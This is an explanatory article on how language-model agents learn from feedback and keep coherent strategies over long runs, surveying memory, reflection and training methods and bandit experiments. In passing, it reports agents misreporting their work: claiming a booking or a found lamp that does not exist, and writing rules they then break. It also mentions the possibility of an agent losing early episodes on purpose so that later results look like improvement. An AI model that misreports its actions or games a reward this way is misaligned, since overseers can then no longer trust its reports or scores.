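# How AI agents revise strategies from feedback, and whether they stay coherent over long runs

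## What it means for an AI agent to revise a strategy and stay coherent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions instead of only writing answers. It may search the web, order stock from a supplier or play a card in a game. It then reads the result and chooses again. Researchers put such agents into games and simulated businesses to find out whether they change their approach when results are poor, and whether they can maintain a sensible approach over hundreds or thousands of decisions.

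Suppose an agent's goal is to make as much profit as possible from a drinks stand over a simulated year. Each drink costs the stand $1.50 and sells for $3, and the stand sells about 26 a day. Then sales fall to 20. The agent may cut the price that evening and leave it there. It may record that demand drops above $2.50 and use that record months later. Or it may go on testing prices through the year and keep whichever adds most to profit. Someone watching only that evening could see the same price cut in all three cases.

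A strategy here is a rule or plan that governs many actions, such as "stay just below the rival's price". A single price cut is an action. Feedback is any information from the environment about how well an action worked, from that day's revenue to a refund request weeks later. An agent revises its strategy when feedback leads it to change the rule or plan and its later actions reflect the change.

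### The loop, and what the model carries through it

Anthropic's December 2024 guide *Building effective agents* describes agents as models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". At the drinks stand, each turn of the loop starts with an observation, a few lines of text giving the day's sales, the cash balance and the stock. The model writes some reasoning and chooses an action, such as setting the price to $2.50. Ordinary software carries out the action, the simulated day passes, and the next lines of text arrive. The guide separates agents from workflows, where programmers fix the order of the steps in code. If the code contains the rule "cut the price by a tenth whenever sales drop", the price will respond to sales, but the strategy was chosen by a programmer rather than the model.

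The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the tools, the instructions, any memory, and the rules for shortening the history when it grows too long. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. A good result at the drinks stand therefore reflects both, and the same model could do better or worse with a different harness.

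An agent's experience can change its later behaviour only by changing the language model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts, or its context, the text in front of it at the moment. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) writes the model's behaviour as a policy π_θ(· | c), which assigns probabilities to what the model might do next, given the context c and the weights θ. Most developers leave the weights fixed during operation because changing them is expensive and complicated. All adaptation then has to come through the input, as *Memento-Skills* (2026) notes. One exception is the agent in *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026), which writes experience into a small set of added weights while it works.

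The context window limits how much text the model can take into account at once. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares it to working memory and gives its size as one million tokens (words or pieces of words) for the company's current main models. Anthropic's tutorial *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* equates that to about three copies of *Moby-Dick* and explains that the software sends the whole window to the model again at every turn. The model itself keeps nothing between turns. On day 200, the drinks agent can use what happened on day 12 only if the text from that day is still in the window or a summary of it has been added.

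Long runs produce more text than fits in the model's context window. Many harnesses then ask the model to summarise the history and replace the original with the summary, which may drop details. Others delete older turns without summarising them. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents in a simulated startup, the harness keeps only the last 20 turns and a scratchpad, so the agent loses anything older that it did not write down. A larger window helps less than one might expect, because accuracy falls as the text grows. Anthropic describes this decline as gradual. The length of the text is also distinct from the length of the task. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, reserves "long-horizon" for tasks that need many decisions in sequence, whether or not the record of them fits in one window.

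### Why researchers use a sandbox

A sandbox is a closed environment, such as a game or a simulation, whose events should have no effect outside it. In its guide, Anthropic recommends extensive testing in a sandbox because an agent's errors can compound. For research, the bigger advantage is that an experimenter can restart the same simulated business, such as a drinks stand, from the same day as often as the budget allows.

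Repetition matters because the same model with the same instructions behaves differently on different attempts, so one impressive year at the drinks stand could be luck. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. A sandbox also lets the experimenter score the end state rather than the agent's account of it. An agent may say it has booked a flight, but the score depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

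The sandbox also records a trace of the agent's observations, stated reasoning and actions in sequence, so an experimenter can check whether the price cut came before or after the bad sales figures. In such studies, a run is one continuous stretch from start to finish, like the stand's simulated year. An episode is one complete play in a repeated series. If the stand is reset to day 1 and the agent keeps its notes, any improvement caused by those notes is cross-episode learning.

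### Acting on part of the picture

Researchers commonly describe these environments as partially observable Markov decision processes. When the agent acts, the state of the world changes in a way that depends on the current state, the action and often chance. The agent then receives an observation that reveals only part of the new state. A reward function defines what counts as doing well. At the drinks stand, the state includes how much people want drinks, what the rival down the road charges and whether the sign has fallen over, but the agent sees only that it sold 20 drinks.

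The agent has to infer the rest from history. The textbook method is to keep a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state, and update it after every action and observation. Suppose the agent gives even odds that average demand at the stand is still 26 a day at $3 or has dropped to 20. If customers arrive independently of one another, a day with exactly 20 sales is about 2.1 times as likely if demand has dropped as if it hasn't. One such day is weak evidence, moving the odds to roughly two to one in favor of a drop. Five in a row move them to about 43 to one.

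Language models do not normally run this calculation. To the extent that they have a belief, it is spread across the notes and history in the context and whatever they infer from them. *Beyond Memory* (2026) points out that new observations can invalidate earlier inferences, so an agent with a full history may still be wrong about the present. For example, a note that the rival charges $2.50 misleads the agent once the rival has closed.

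Two simulated businesses show how much the hidden part can vary. In *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), agents run an online store for 365 simulated days. The simulator draws the number of orders at random around a hidden rate that falls as the price rises. The agent is rewarded only for its assets at the end. In *YC-Bench*, nothing is random once a run has begun, but about a third of the clients secretly increase the amount of work after the agent has accepted a job. The agent must use its own failures to work out which clients do this.

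### Reaction and lasting learning

The weakest claim about the drinks agent is that it reacts to feedback. A price cut after a bad day suggests this but doesn't establish it, because the agent might have cut the price anyway. Rerunning the stand with sales held at 26 would give better evidence. If the agent leaves the price alone in those runs and cuts it in the others, the sales figures caused the cut.

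An agent's reaction to feedback can disappear once the text that prompted it leaves the context window. The agent might cut the price in January and, after the January figures have left the window, go back to $3 in June with no record of having tried it. Learning lasts only if the earlier experience still shapes behaviour after the raw record is gone. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) accordingly defines learning in agents as using interactions and feedback to update the weights, the persistent state of the harness (such as notes), or both. *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey preprint by Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), similarly distinguishes fixes that an agent keeps as reusable assets from patches that exist only in the current context.

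A note in a file is not enough to show that an agent has learned something lasting. In one *YC-Bench* run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down a correct formula for judging whether a job was feasible and a rule to take one task at a time. On the next turn, it accepted four tasks without inspecting any. He et al. conclude that an agent has to perceive, record, retrieve and then act consistently, and that current models fail at different points in this process. At the drinks stand, there would be evidence of lasting learning if a copy of the agent with the January note set different prices from a copy without it in the same June.

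What an agent learns in this sense need not be correct. Shi and colleagues report a run in which Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that removing weak products would send more customers to the remaining ones. This was false, because demand for each product in the simulator was independent of the others. The model kept the conclusion anyway, and the store went from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322.

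### Coherence over a long run

*The Horizon Gap* describes coherence as actions that remain consistent with "a single evolving representation of the goal and the plan toward it". Shi and colleagues divide the idea into two parts, which is useful because the evidence for each part looks different.

Operational coherence means that the agent keeps acting and following up its earlier decisions for the whole run. At the drinks stand, this would mean still ordering cups in November and dealing with the complaint about October's lemonade. An experimenter can measure most of this by counting. *MerchantBench*, for example, uses the share of decision points at which the agent does anything in the store. But activity is easy to produce and doesn't ensure good results. Shi and colleagues also ran a fixed program that checked the store daily, removed dead products and filled the gaps from a market report.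 It stayed active throughout without learning anything, and finished with about a ninth of the human participants' net assets.

Strategic coherence means keeping decisions aimed at the long-term goal while revising the strategy as the evidence warrants. Shi and colleagues call these goal consistency and evidence-calibrated adaptation. An agent can learn something true and still fail on goal consistency. Suppose the price of $2.50 does bring sales back to 26 a day. The stand then earns $26 a day before other costs, whereas 20 sales at $3 earned $30. The agent is right that demand drops above $2.50, but if it cuts the price for that reason, it gives up profit for sales without noticing.

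Adaptation is harder to judge because an agent can change its strategy too little or too much. An agent that holds its price at $3 through a winter in which hardly anyone buys is too rigid. But even if average demand stays at 26 sales a day, chance alone will produce a day of 20 or fewer about one day in seven, or some 50 times a year. An agent that changes its price each time has no real strategy, and it never keeps a price long enough to compare it with another. To distinguish a profit of $30 a day from $26 with reasonable confidence (a gap of two standard errors), the stand would need about 18 days at each price. Using the worse price for 18 days loses about $72 in profit, which is small compared with a year's takings if the agent then uses the result.

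So coherence needs both persistence and change. *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (2026) refers to this tension by its older name in machine learning, the balance between stability and plasticity. One workable reading is that the goal should stay fixed, the strategy should change when enough evidence has built up, and individual actions may change daily. Chu and colleagues distinguish re-planning within an existing model of the world from revising the model itself, which becomes necessary when predictions keep failing and no new plan helps. For example, if no price restores sales, the agent should stop adjusting prices and check the sign.

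A patient agent and a rigid one may both hold $3 for two weeks. Their actions differ only once the evidence is strong enough for the patient agent to move. We can therefore learn little about strategic coherence from a short run, even one with a good score.

### Autonomy

An agent is autonomous if it does all this without people, or code written in advance, making decisions for it. Coherent behavior doesn't show that an agent is autonomous. Anthropic's guide treats pauses for human feedback, at checkpoints or when the agent gets stuck, as a normal part of how agents work. If the drinks agent asks the owner every Sunday whether its prices still make sense, the stand may run coherently all year, partly because of the owner's answers. An agent that works without any help is more autonomous, but it may still lose coherence within a few months.

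To support a claim of autonomy, an experimenter needs a record of every human intervention during the run and an account of what the harness contributed. The harness can contribute a lot. In *YC-Bench*, for example, the standing instructions give the agent a five-step routine to repeat every turn, tell it to save reusable rules, and warn it that not all clients are reliable. The simulator also moves time forward if the agent sits idle for five turns. This help isn't a flaw in the benchmark, which tests planning and consistent execution, but a model that scores well has done so after being told what to do each turn and what to watch out for.

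## How agents turn feedback into changed behaviour

Most methods turn feedback into changed behaviour through the agent's context. They differ in what text they keep, who writes it and when the agent rereads it. Some keep the whole record, while others replace it with a paragraph of self-criticism, a list of lessons or a working program. Newer methods train the model's weights in advance so that the model makes better use of its own failed attempts.

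A failed episode from *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the differences. In ALFWorld, a text game set in household rooms, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It searched the drawers and then went to desk 1, where the game listed both a mug and a desk lamp among the objects. It picked up the mug, but then decided that it still had to find a lamp and moved on to desk 2, which had none. There it wrote that it had found a lamp, tried twice to use it, and failed.

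### Keeping the history, or shortening it

The simplest harness copies every observation and action into the context, and the agent reads all of it at every turn. Nobody has to judge what matters. If the agent tried the same room again, it would start with something like this, only longer:

> The agent searched the drawers, then went to desk 1, where it found a credit card, a desk lamp, a laptop, a mug, a pen and a pencil. It took the mug and tried to go to desk 1 again, but nothing happened. It then went to desk 2, where it found an alarm clock, a bowl, a mug and two pencils. It used the desk lamp twice, but nothing happened either time, and it failed the task.

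The lamp's location is in there, but it was also in the agent's context during the first attempt, a few lines before the agent walked away from the lamp. Having a fact in context doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it.

When a harness has to shorten the history, it can trim long tool outputs as well as drop or summarise old turns. In the mug episode, a summary might read "searched the drawers and desk 1, took the mug, could not find a lamp". That matches what the agent believed but omits the one fact it needed. Once the harness deletes the original, the agent can recover that fact only by searching the room again. *From Memory to Skills* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by keeping trimmed records of individual steps outside the context. Each lesson links to the steps that support it, and the agent can fall back on the records when no lesson fits.

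Agents can improve more from short reflections on earlier attempts than from complete records of them. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained small models to retry tasks using raw records of earlier attempts, written reflections on them, or both. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the models solved 34.8% of tasks within three attempts using raw records, 56.4% using reflections and 55.9% using both. Reflections alone also did best in MineSweeper and in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must buy a product that fits a description. The WebShop margin was small, at 92.8% against 89.3% for raw records. Jiang and colleagues suspect that reflections help because they are more concise and focused.

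### Reflections on a failed attempt

Reflexion, the method that popularised such reflections in 2023, divides the work between an actor, an evaluator and a reflection model. The actor plays an episode, and the evaluator assesses whether it went well. If it didn't, the reflection model generates a short diagnosis with a plan from the trace, and the harness adds this to the actor's context for the next attempt. The harness usually keeps only the last one to three reflections. In ALFWorld, the evaluator could be a simple rule that triggered a reflection when the agent had repeated an action with the same result for more than three cycles or taken more than 30 actions.

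After the mug episode, the agent wrote a reflection that comes to this:

> I planned to find a mug and then a lamp. I should have looked for the lamp first. The lamp was on desk 1. Next time I will go to desk 1, find the lamp, then look for the mug.

On the second attempt the agent went straight to desk 1, took the mug, switched on the lamp and succeeded. It again took the mug first, which suggests that it did not correct its order of search, although Shinn and colleagues present the result that way. The location recorded in its reflection helped. The reflection also contained a doubtful rule, which the agent happened not to need.

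Over 12 attempts, the Reflexion agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks. An agent that retried without reflections stopped improving between the sixth and seventh attempts. But each attempt took place in the same room with the same objects, so a note about desk 1 stayed true from one attempt to the next, though it would be useless in another house.

### Lessons for other tasks

Zhao and colleagues introduced ExpeL later in 2023 to learn lessons that apply to new tasks. The agent first collects successes and failures on practice tasks. A language model compares them and keeps a list of general insights, which it can add to, edit, or vote up and down. On a new task, the agent reads the list along with records of similar past successes.

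Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, do this while the agent works through a stream of tasks. After each one, a language model judges from the trace whether the agent succeeded, without seeing the right answer. It then writes several memory items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a longer explanation. Successes supply strategies and failures supply warnings. When a new task arrives, the harness searches for the most similar past tasks and puts their items into the agent's instructions. An item from the mug episode might read (the wording is invented):

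An agent should compare everything in view with everything the task requires before it leaves a location. One agent took the mug from desk 1 and left to look for a lamp that was on the same desk.

This would help in a different room, where the reflection would not. But it no longer includes this lamp's location, so it might help less on an immediate retry.

On 684 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark built on simulated websites, ReasoningBank raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8% and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 41.7% to 46.3%. The evidence for transfer to unlike tasks is weaker, because on the 29 tasks that span several websites, the gain over the best rival method was only one or two tasks per model. Including lessons from failures helped on the shopping tasks, where Flash solved 39.0% without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with lessons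 from both.

The judge is an obvious weakness, since mistaking a failure for a success will produce a bad strategy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their judge was right 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks. When they simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%, results hardly changed, though a perfect judge gave the best result. This is reassuring about scattered errors, but less so about a judge that repeats the same mistake, because the simulation flipped labels at random. The harness also only adds items to the store, so a bad one stays there.

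Agentic Context Engineering, a 2025 method, maintains a "playbook" of short entries that the agent reads before acting. One model call draws lessons from records of the agent's runs, and another turns them into small additions or edits, which ordinary code merges into the playbook. The method avoids having a model rewrite the whole playbook after every task, because repeated rewriting tends to make it shorter and vaguer. The playbook can still become cluttered, and entries may contradict each other.

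### Workflows and skills

A workflow is a reusable procedure with the task-specific details removed. In Agent Workflow Memory (Wang et al., 2024), a language model extracts workflows from successful traces and adds them to the agent's context for later tasks. It might extract "go to the place with the lamp, take the object, switch on the lamp" from the successful retry of the mug task, but it would extract nothing from the failed attempt.

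Reusing workflows helps when tasks repeat a pattern, but can mislead the agent when they only appear to. In Ouyang and colleagues' experiments, workflows raised Flash's overall WebArena score from 40.5% to 44.1%. On tasks spanning several websites, the agent solved one of 29 with workflows and three without any memory, but this difference is too small to show that workflows did harm. When the workflows were drawn from failed traces as well as successful ones, the agent's shopping score fell from 44.4% to 42.2%, presumably because the method had no way to mark a failed procedure as one to avoid.

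Voyager, a Minecraft agent from 2023, stores programs. GPT-4 writes code for a task such as making a tool, the game runs it, and GPT-4 revises it in response to errors and the game state. If another GPT-4 call judges the task complete, the harness saves the program with a description, and the agent can retrieve it later or build larger programs from it. Saved code is more consistent than saved advice because it does the same thing every time the agent calls it, but it also repeats any hidden mistake. If a program works only near a forest and nobody records that limit, the agent may use it in a desert, where it will fail.

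Tang and colleagues try to record such limits. Their system turns a recurring procedure into a skill only after the procedure has appeared in several episodes, has an estimated benefit above a threshold and has stopped needing substantial rewrites. Each skill includes conditions for its use and a reliability estimate, calculated as (successes + 1) / (uses + 2). An untried skill therefore starts at one half and drops to one third if its first use fails. The system can retire skills that keep failing.

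To estimate benefit, the system has to divide credit for an episode among its steps. The last step receives the final result R. Each earlier step t receives V_t = αR + (1 − α)γV_(t+1), where γ is a discount below 1 and α, between 0 and 1, is a model's rating of how well the agent explained that step. Steps with concrete, well-supported explanations take more of their value directly from the result, while the others take more from the discounted value of the next step. This method can misassign credit because a language model can write a persuasive explanation for a step that made no difference.

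On EvoAgentBench, a benchmark covering five kinds of work, this system solved 14 of 26 software engineering tasks (53.85%), against 10 (38.46%) for an agent with no memory. Several rival methods did worse than the agent with no memory in at least one domain, and two of them solved 7 of the software engineering tasks (26.92%). With only 26 tasks, a few lucky or unlucky results could change the ranking. Some of the researchers also work for MemTensor, the company that publishes the code.

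### Rewriting the agent's instructions

Some methods revise the standing instructions that govern every action. GEPA (Agrawal et al., 2025) runs a system on sample tasks, then has a language model read the traces and feedback and propose a better prompt. It keeps several candidate prompts that do best on different tasks, because the prompt with the best overall score may lack a useful idea found in another. The search usually takes place before deployment, and the agent then uses the selected prompt.

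EvoTest, also from 2025, does this between plays of a text adventure. One agent plays a complete episode, then a second model reads the transcript and proposes a new configuration for the next episode. The changes can include a rewritten prompt, updated memory, different settings and new routines for using tools. For the mug task, the new prompt might tell the agent to list every object in view before moving.

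Such a change affects the agent from its first action, so the agent doesn't have to retrieve the right note at the right moment. But a bad revision also takes effect from the first action. Scores are noisy, so a lucky episode can make a poor configuration look like an improvement. With several changes at once, it's hard to tell which one helped.

### Training a model to learn from its attempts

All of these methods rely on a model that can already use advice about its past attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely, doesn't train this ability directly. It rewards each attempt separately, so the model gets no reward for using one attempt to gather information for the next.

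LaMer, the method that Jiang and colleagues developed, rewards a sequence of attempts. The agent gets up to three tries at the same task from the same starting point. It writes a reflection after each failure and stops once it succeeds. Training maximises

J(θ) = E[ Σ_n γ_traj^n Σ_t γ_step^t r_t^(n) ],

where r_t^(n) is the reward at step t of episode n, counting from zero. The discount γ_step applies within an episode, and γ_traj applies from one episode to the next. An action in the first attempt can therefore earn credit for a success in the third. So can the text of a reflection, which training reinforces according to the reward in the following episode.

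Suppose one policy always plays for an immediate win, succeeds 40% of the time and learns nothing from losing. Another uses its first attempt to explore, succeeding only 20% of the time, and then succeeds 80% of the time on each later attempt. Training on single episodes favours the first policy. LaMer gives a reward of 10 for success and discounts it by a factor of γ_traj, 0.6 by default, for each earlier attempt. With up to three attempts, stopping at the first success and ignoring the discount within episodes, the expected return is 5.96 for the first policy and 6.30 for the one that explores. If γ_traj is lowered to 0.3, the first policy does better, with 4.85 against 4.04.

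Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and compared LaMer with several standard methods, of which GiGPO was the strongest. Both kinds of training used the same number of episodes per update. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt and within three attempts.

| Method | Sokoban | MineSweeper | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, no memory | 6.8 → 12.9 | 4.5 → 8.6 | 1.4 → 2.3 |
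| No training, Reflexion | 6.4 → 12.1 | 5.5 → 9.8 | 2.7 → 3.5 |
| GiGPO | 41.6 → 44.1 | 52.0 → 55.1 | 73.4 → 75.2 |
| LaMer | 42.4 → 55.9 | 44.1 → 74.4 | 67.8 → 89.1 |

The untrained model without memory nearly doubled its score over three attempts because more attempts gave it more chances to succeed. Rising success over attempts therefore does not by itself show learning. LaMer's success rises much more than GiGPO's, and is lower on the first attempt in MineSweeper and WebShop, as one would expect if the model were giving up some early success to explore.

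GiGPO had no memory in this comparison, which could explain part of LaMer's advantage, so Jiang and colleagues gave the GiGPO agents the same records and reflections. The agents' scores within three attempts rose to 47.9% in Sokoban and 60.4% in MineSweeper, and fell slightly to 74.0% in WebShop. LaMer still led by 8 to 15 points, which is good evidence that its training taught the model to use its past attempts. The skill also carried over to related household tasks absent from training. On tasks that involved cooling an object, LaMer scored 81.0%, against 58.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning. LaMer took about twice as long to train, because the attempts within a sequence have to run one after another.

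*MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to games against opponents. The reward for each episode is the improvement in score over the previous episode, R(τ_n) − R(τ_(n−1)), with the score before the first episode set to zero. Over three episodes, the rewards sum to R(τ_1) + [R(τ_2) − R(τ_1)] + [R(τ_3) − R(τ_2)], which reduces to R(τ_3). Without discounting, only the final result counts, so an agent gains nothing by losing early on purpose to make its later results look like improvement. *MAGE* applies a discount of 0.6 between episodes, so the earlier results no longer cancel exactly.

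Opponents in MAGE stay the same within a sequence of games and change between sequences. In tic-tac-toe, some search ahead, some follow a favourite pattern and some move at random. The agent has to work out which kind it is facing from its reflections and the current game. During training, Yang and colleagues compare results only among games against the same kind of opponent, since otherwise a win over a weak player would look like good strategy. When they mixed opponents within a comparison group, tic-tac-toe success fell from 67.2% to 54.7%.

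In the MAGE team's tests, MAGE reached 67.2% against a searching opponent, compared with 60.2% for LaMer and 41.4% for GiGPO. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, it only tied with GiGPO at 65.6%. In WebShop it reached 100%, but it had up to five attempts at each task and needed to succeed only once. LaMer scored 70.3% on WebShop in the same comparison, well below the 89.1% that Jiang and colleagues reported. The two teams used different settings, including whether the model could reason at length while acting, so the size of MAGE's lead is uncertain. The tests also don't show whether the agent would notice that a strategy had stopped working, because no opponent changed its style partway through a sequence.

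### Wrong lessons and unused ones

A lesson can do harm when it is wrong and the agent follows it. The MerchantBench store that shrank from 47 products to three is an example, and it suggests why such lessons last. Once the agent had removed a product, it could no longer see how much that product would have sold. Similarly, a household agent that wrote "there is nothing useful on desk 1" and followed that rule would never discover the lamp there.

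Reflections can also contradict the evidence they are supposed to summarise. In a MineSweeper game that Jiang and colleagues reproduce, the agent hit a mine at row 6, column 3, and its first reflection recorded this correctly. After a second failure, it wrote a new plan that included opening the same square. The board had not changed, so following the plan would have lost the game again.

An agent may write down a correct lesson and never act on it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, wrote a rule to take one job at a time and accepted four on the next turn. Shinn and colleagues found a similar failure when they tested GPT-4 on 50 difficult Rust programming problems. When the agent wrote and ran its own tests but skipped the written reflection, it solved 60%, the same as with a single attempt and no feedback. The tests caught errors, but the agent's revisions did not address them. With both tests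 and reflections, it solved 68%.

These failures need different remedies. An agent with a wrong lesson has to keep testing it, or at least track how often it works. More testing won't help if the agent doesn't use the lesson, but the harness might present it when the agent makes a decision, or training might reward the model for acting on it, as LaMer does.

### When reflection helps

The same Rust experiment shows how much reflection depends on reliable feedback. When the agent reflected without running tests, its success rate fell to 52%, below the 60% it reached with no reflection. It couldn't tell whether a program was already correct, so it kept editing and broke some correct programs.

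Misleading feedback also hurts performance. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, only 1.4% of the programs that passed the agent's own tests were wrong, and Reflexion raised GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 91.0%. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, 16.3% of passing programs were wrong. The agent stopped working on these because they appeared finished, and GPT-4's score fell from 80.1% to 77.1% with Reflexion.

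How much reflection helps also depends on the strength of the model. Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2025), in *Positive Experience Reflection for Agents in Interactive Text Environments*, tested Reflexion on 30 kinds of simulated science experiment, scored from 0 to 100. With GPT-4o, Reflexion averaged 45.3, compared with 36.0 for an agent that reasoned before acting but kept no reflections. The gain was under 3 points with Mistral Large 2 and just over 1 with Llama 3.1 8B. Reflexion also had up to four rounds, so some of its gain may come from the extra attempts. Individual tasks showed large losses as well as gains. With GPT-4o, the score on a friction task rose from 43.1 to 100, while the score on one of the tasks on powering a circuit fell from 55.6 to 24.7.

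Reflection helps little if the agent can't think of anything different to try. Shinn and colleagues stopped their WebShop experiment after four attempts because the agent was not improving and its reflections were unhelpful. In ALFWorld, the agent could see which actions were possible, but in WebShop it had to invent better search terms.

What an agent reflects on also matters. Lippmann and colleagues had an agent write notes about each subgoal it completed as well as about its failures, and let it use them immediately, within the same attempt. With GPT-4o, it averaged 54.6, against 44.9 when it reflected only on failures and 42.3 only on successes. On one genetics task, the failure-only agent completed several subgoals and then got stuck at its first mistake. They suspect this happened because it had no record of what it had been doing right.

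## Experiments on small decision tasks with a known best answer

In a small enough task, an experimenter can calculate the best response to each piece of feedback and compare it with what the agent did. In *ECHO* (Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy, 2026), for example, the agent tries to find a secret number from 1 to 100 by asking about its properties, and the experimenters count the candidates that remain after each answer. Asking whether the number is even removes 50 of the 100. Asking next whether it is odd removes none, so that question is a mistake even if the agent goes on to find the number. A small model trained with a reward for the share of candidates each question removed asked fewer useless questions than one trained with a single score for the whole game.

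Researchers can grade choices in these small tasks more exactly than a price cut at the drinks stand, but the tasks leave out most of what makes the stand hard to run. Many last 100 choices or fewer, the result of each choice arrives immediately, and the harness usually repeats the goal in every prompt. An agent that does badly here has trouble using feedback, since it had little chance to forget what it was doing. Success on these tasks doesn't show that an agent can keep track of its goal over a simulated year.

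### Choosing among options with unknown payoffs

The simplest of these tasks is the bandit, a repeated choice among options with unknown rewards. Suppose option A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, option B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4, and each otherwise gives 0. The agent sees only the reward of the option it picks. It might try each option once and then always pick the one with the higher average. With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, A gives 0 on its first try and B gives 1. A's average then stays at 0 and B's stays above 0, so the agent picks B forever and gets 0.2 less per choice, on average, than it would from A.

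The 16% is a minimum because neither option gives a reward on the first try in another 24% of runs. If the agent breaks ties at random, it keeps trying both until one gives a reward, then stays with that one. B is first to do so in 40% of these cases, which adds 9.6 percentage points, so the agent ends up permanently on the worse option in at least 25.6% of runs. Longer runs don't help because the agent no longer tries the better option and so can't learn that it is better.

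Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms escape this trap by giving a bonus to options that the agent has rarely tried. A common version picks the option with the highest value of

x̄ + √(2 ln t / n),

where x̄ is the option's average payoff, n is the number of times the agent has tried it and t is the total number of choices so far. After the unlucky start, A's score rises while the agent neglects it. Even if B pays every time, the agent returns to A on its seventh choice.

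In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a version with five buttons, one giving a reward with probability 0.6 and the rest with probability 0.4. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 stopped pressing the best button early on and never pressed it again in more than 60% of 20 runs, each 500 choices long. With some other prompts, it failed in the opposite way and kept pressing all the buttons about equally often.

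Only one setup avoided both problems. It used GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a table of each button's average payoff and an instruction to reason step by step. In about one of 40 runs of 200 choices each, it never chose the best button in the second half. When the prompt listed the raw history instead of averages, this happened in about five of 40 runs. That difference could be partly luck. Both rates were well below the 47% for the greedy rule, which always picks the button with the highest average.

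The problem would not have been visible from total reward after 100 choices. GPT-4's median reward was higher with the plainest prompt than with the successful one (0.63 against 0.47, on a scale where always pressing the best button earns 1 on average). Some of the runs with the plain prompt had happened to settle on the best button early. Over 500 choices, the plain prompt fell well behind the standard algorithms. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore relied on whether the agent ever returned to the best button, which they could measure with fewer runs.

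These are old models, but later work found similar habits and looked more closely at their causes. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested three sizes of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. Given 10 buttons and 50 choices, the two larger models tried 6.5 buttons on average and rarely tried a new one after the first 10 choices. Without written reasoning, all three sizes tried only about a quarter of the buttons. The smallest model also tended to choose whichever button appeared most often in its history, even when that button gave low rewards, while the largest mostly avoided this.

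Schmied and colleagues then told the largest model to calculate UCB scores and act on them. It identified the right button 87% of the time. But it chose the best-scoring button among those it had already tried more often (58%) than the button its own calculation favoured (21%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 also broke its own rule in *YC-Bench*.

When the experimenters made the agent try every button once, the largest model came close to UCB's performance. It could use the evidence once it had it, but had not explored enough to collect it on its own. Reinforcement learning raised the share of buttons the smallest model tried by 12 percentage points. Adding a training reward for each new button it tried worked better, raising the share from about 50% to 70%.

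*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) found that GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model committed early to one option. Each model chose repeatedly between two planets that might hold gold, with 200 runs of 100 choices per condition. When both planets paid 25% of the time, the models mostly stuck to one. At the least random settings, they chose the same planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs. This didn't reduce their expected payoff, since the planets were equally good, but it suggests that a few early payoffs can determine which option a model keeps choosing.

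To describe this behaviour, the experimenters fitted a standard learning model to the choices. After each visit, the planet's estimated value V becomes V + A(r − V), where r is the payoff and A is the learning rate. The probability of choosing planet X is

1 / (1 + e^(−τ(V_X − V_Y))),

where a higher τ means more consistent choices. With equal planets, A came out between 0.09 and 0.22, and τ was close to 5, the highest value the fit permitted. Suppose A is 0.2, τ is 5 and both values start at zero. One payoff on X raises the probability of choosing X from 50% to 73%, and a second raises it to 86%. The agent then visits Y less and less, so it has fewer chances to find out that Y pays too.

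The evidence that this rigidity does harm is weaker. When one planet paid 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models typically earned 73 or 74 payoffs, compared with an average of 75 for always choosing the better planet. Staying after a loss is close to optimal when the payoffs are this far apart and never change, although Wang, Ward and Zhang criticize the models for rarely switching. The models also tended to start with planet X, which made the test easier because X was the better planet. They couldn't write out any reasoning, which had helped Gemma 2 try more buttons, because they had to answer with a single character.

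Making a model's output more random is a poor substitute for exploring. At the most random setting, Gemini 2.5 chose the better planet only 65% of the time and earned about 50 payoffs. UCB also tries options that look worse, but when it has little data on them.

### When the payoffs change midway

An agent that has found the best option may keep choosing it after the payoffs change. Suppose it has picked A 50 times with an average of 0.6, and has an average of 0.4 recorded for B. Then the two options swap payoffs. A's lifetime average drifts down towards 0.4 but, luck aside, stays above it, so an agent that compares lifetime averages has no reason to switch. An average of only the last 20 choices would fall from 0.6 to about 0.4, showing that A had become worse. The agent would still have to try B again to learn that B had improved.

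The table of averages that helped GPT-4 would therefore hide this kind of change. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, notes that summaries in general can hide such changes, and that keeping only recent results can lose an older pattern that later returns. To support a claim that a language model adapts to changed conditions, the survey recommends showing that behaviour changes after the shift without any update to the weights, comparing different memory rules, and testing for errors caused by outdated context.

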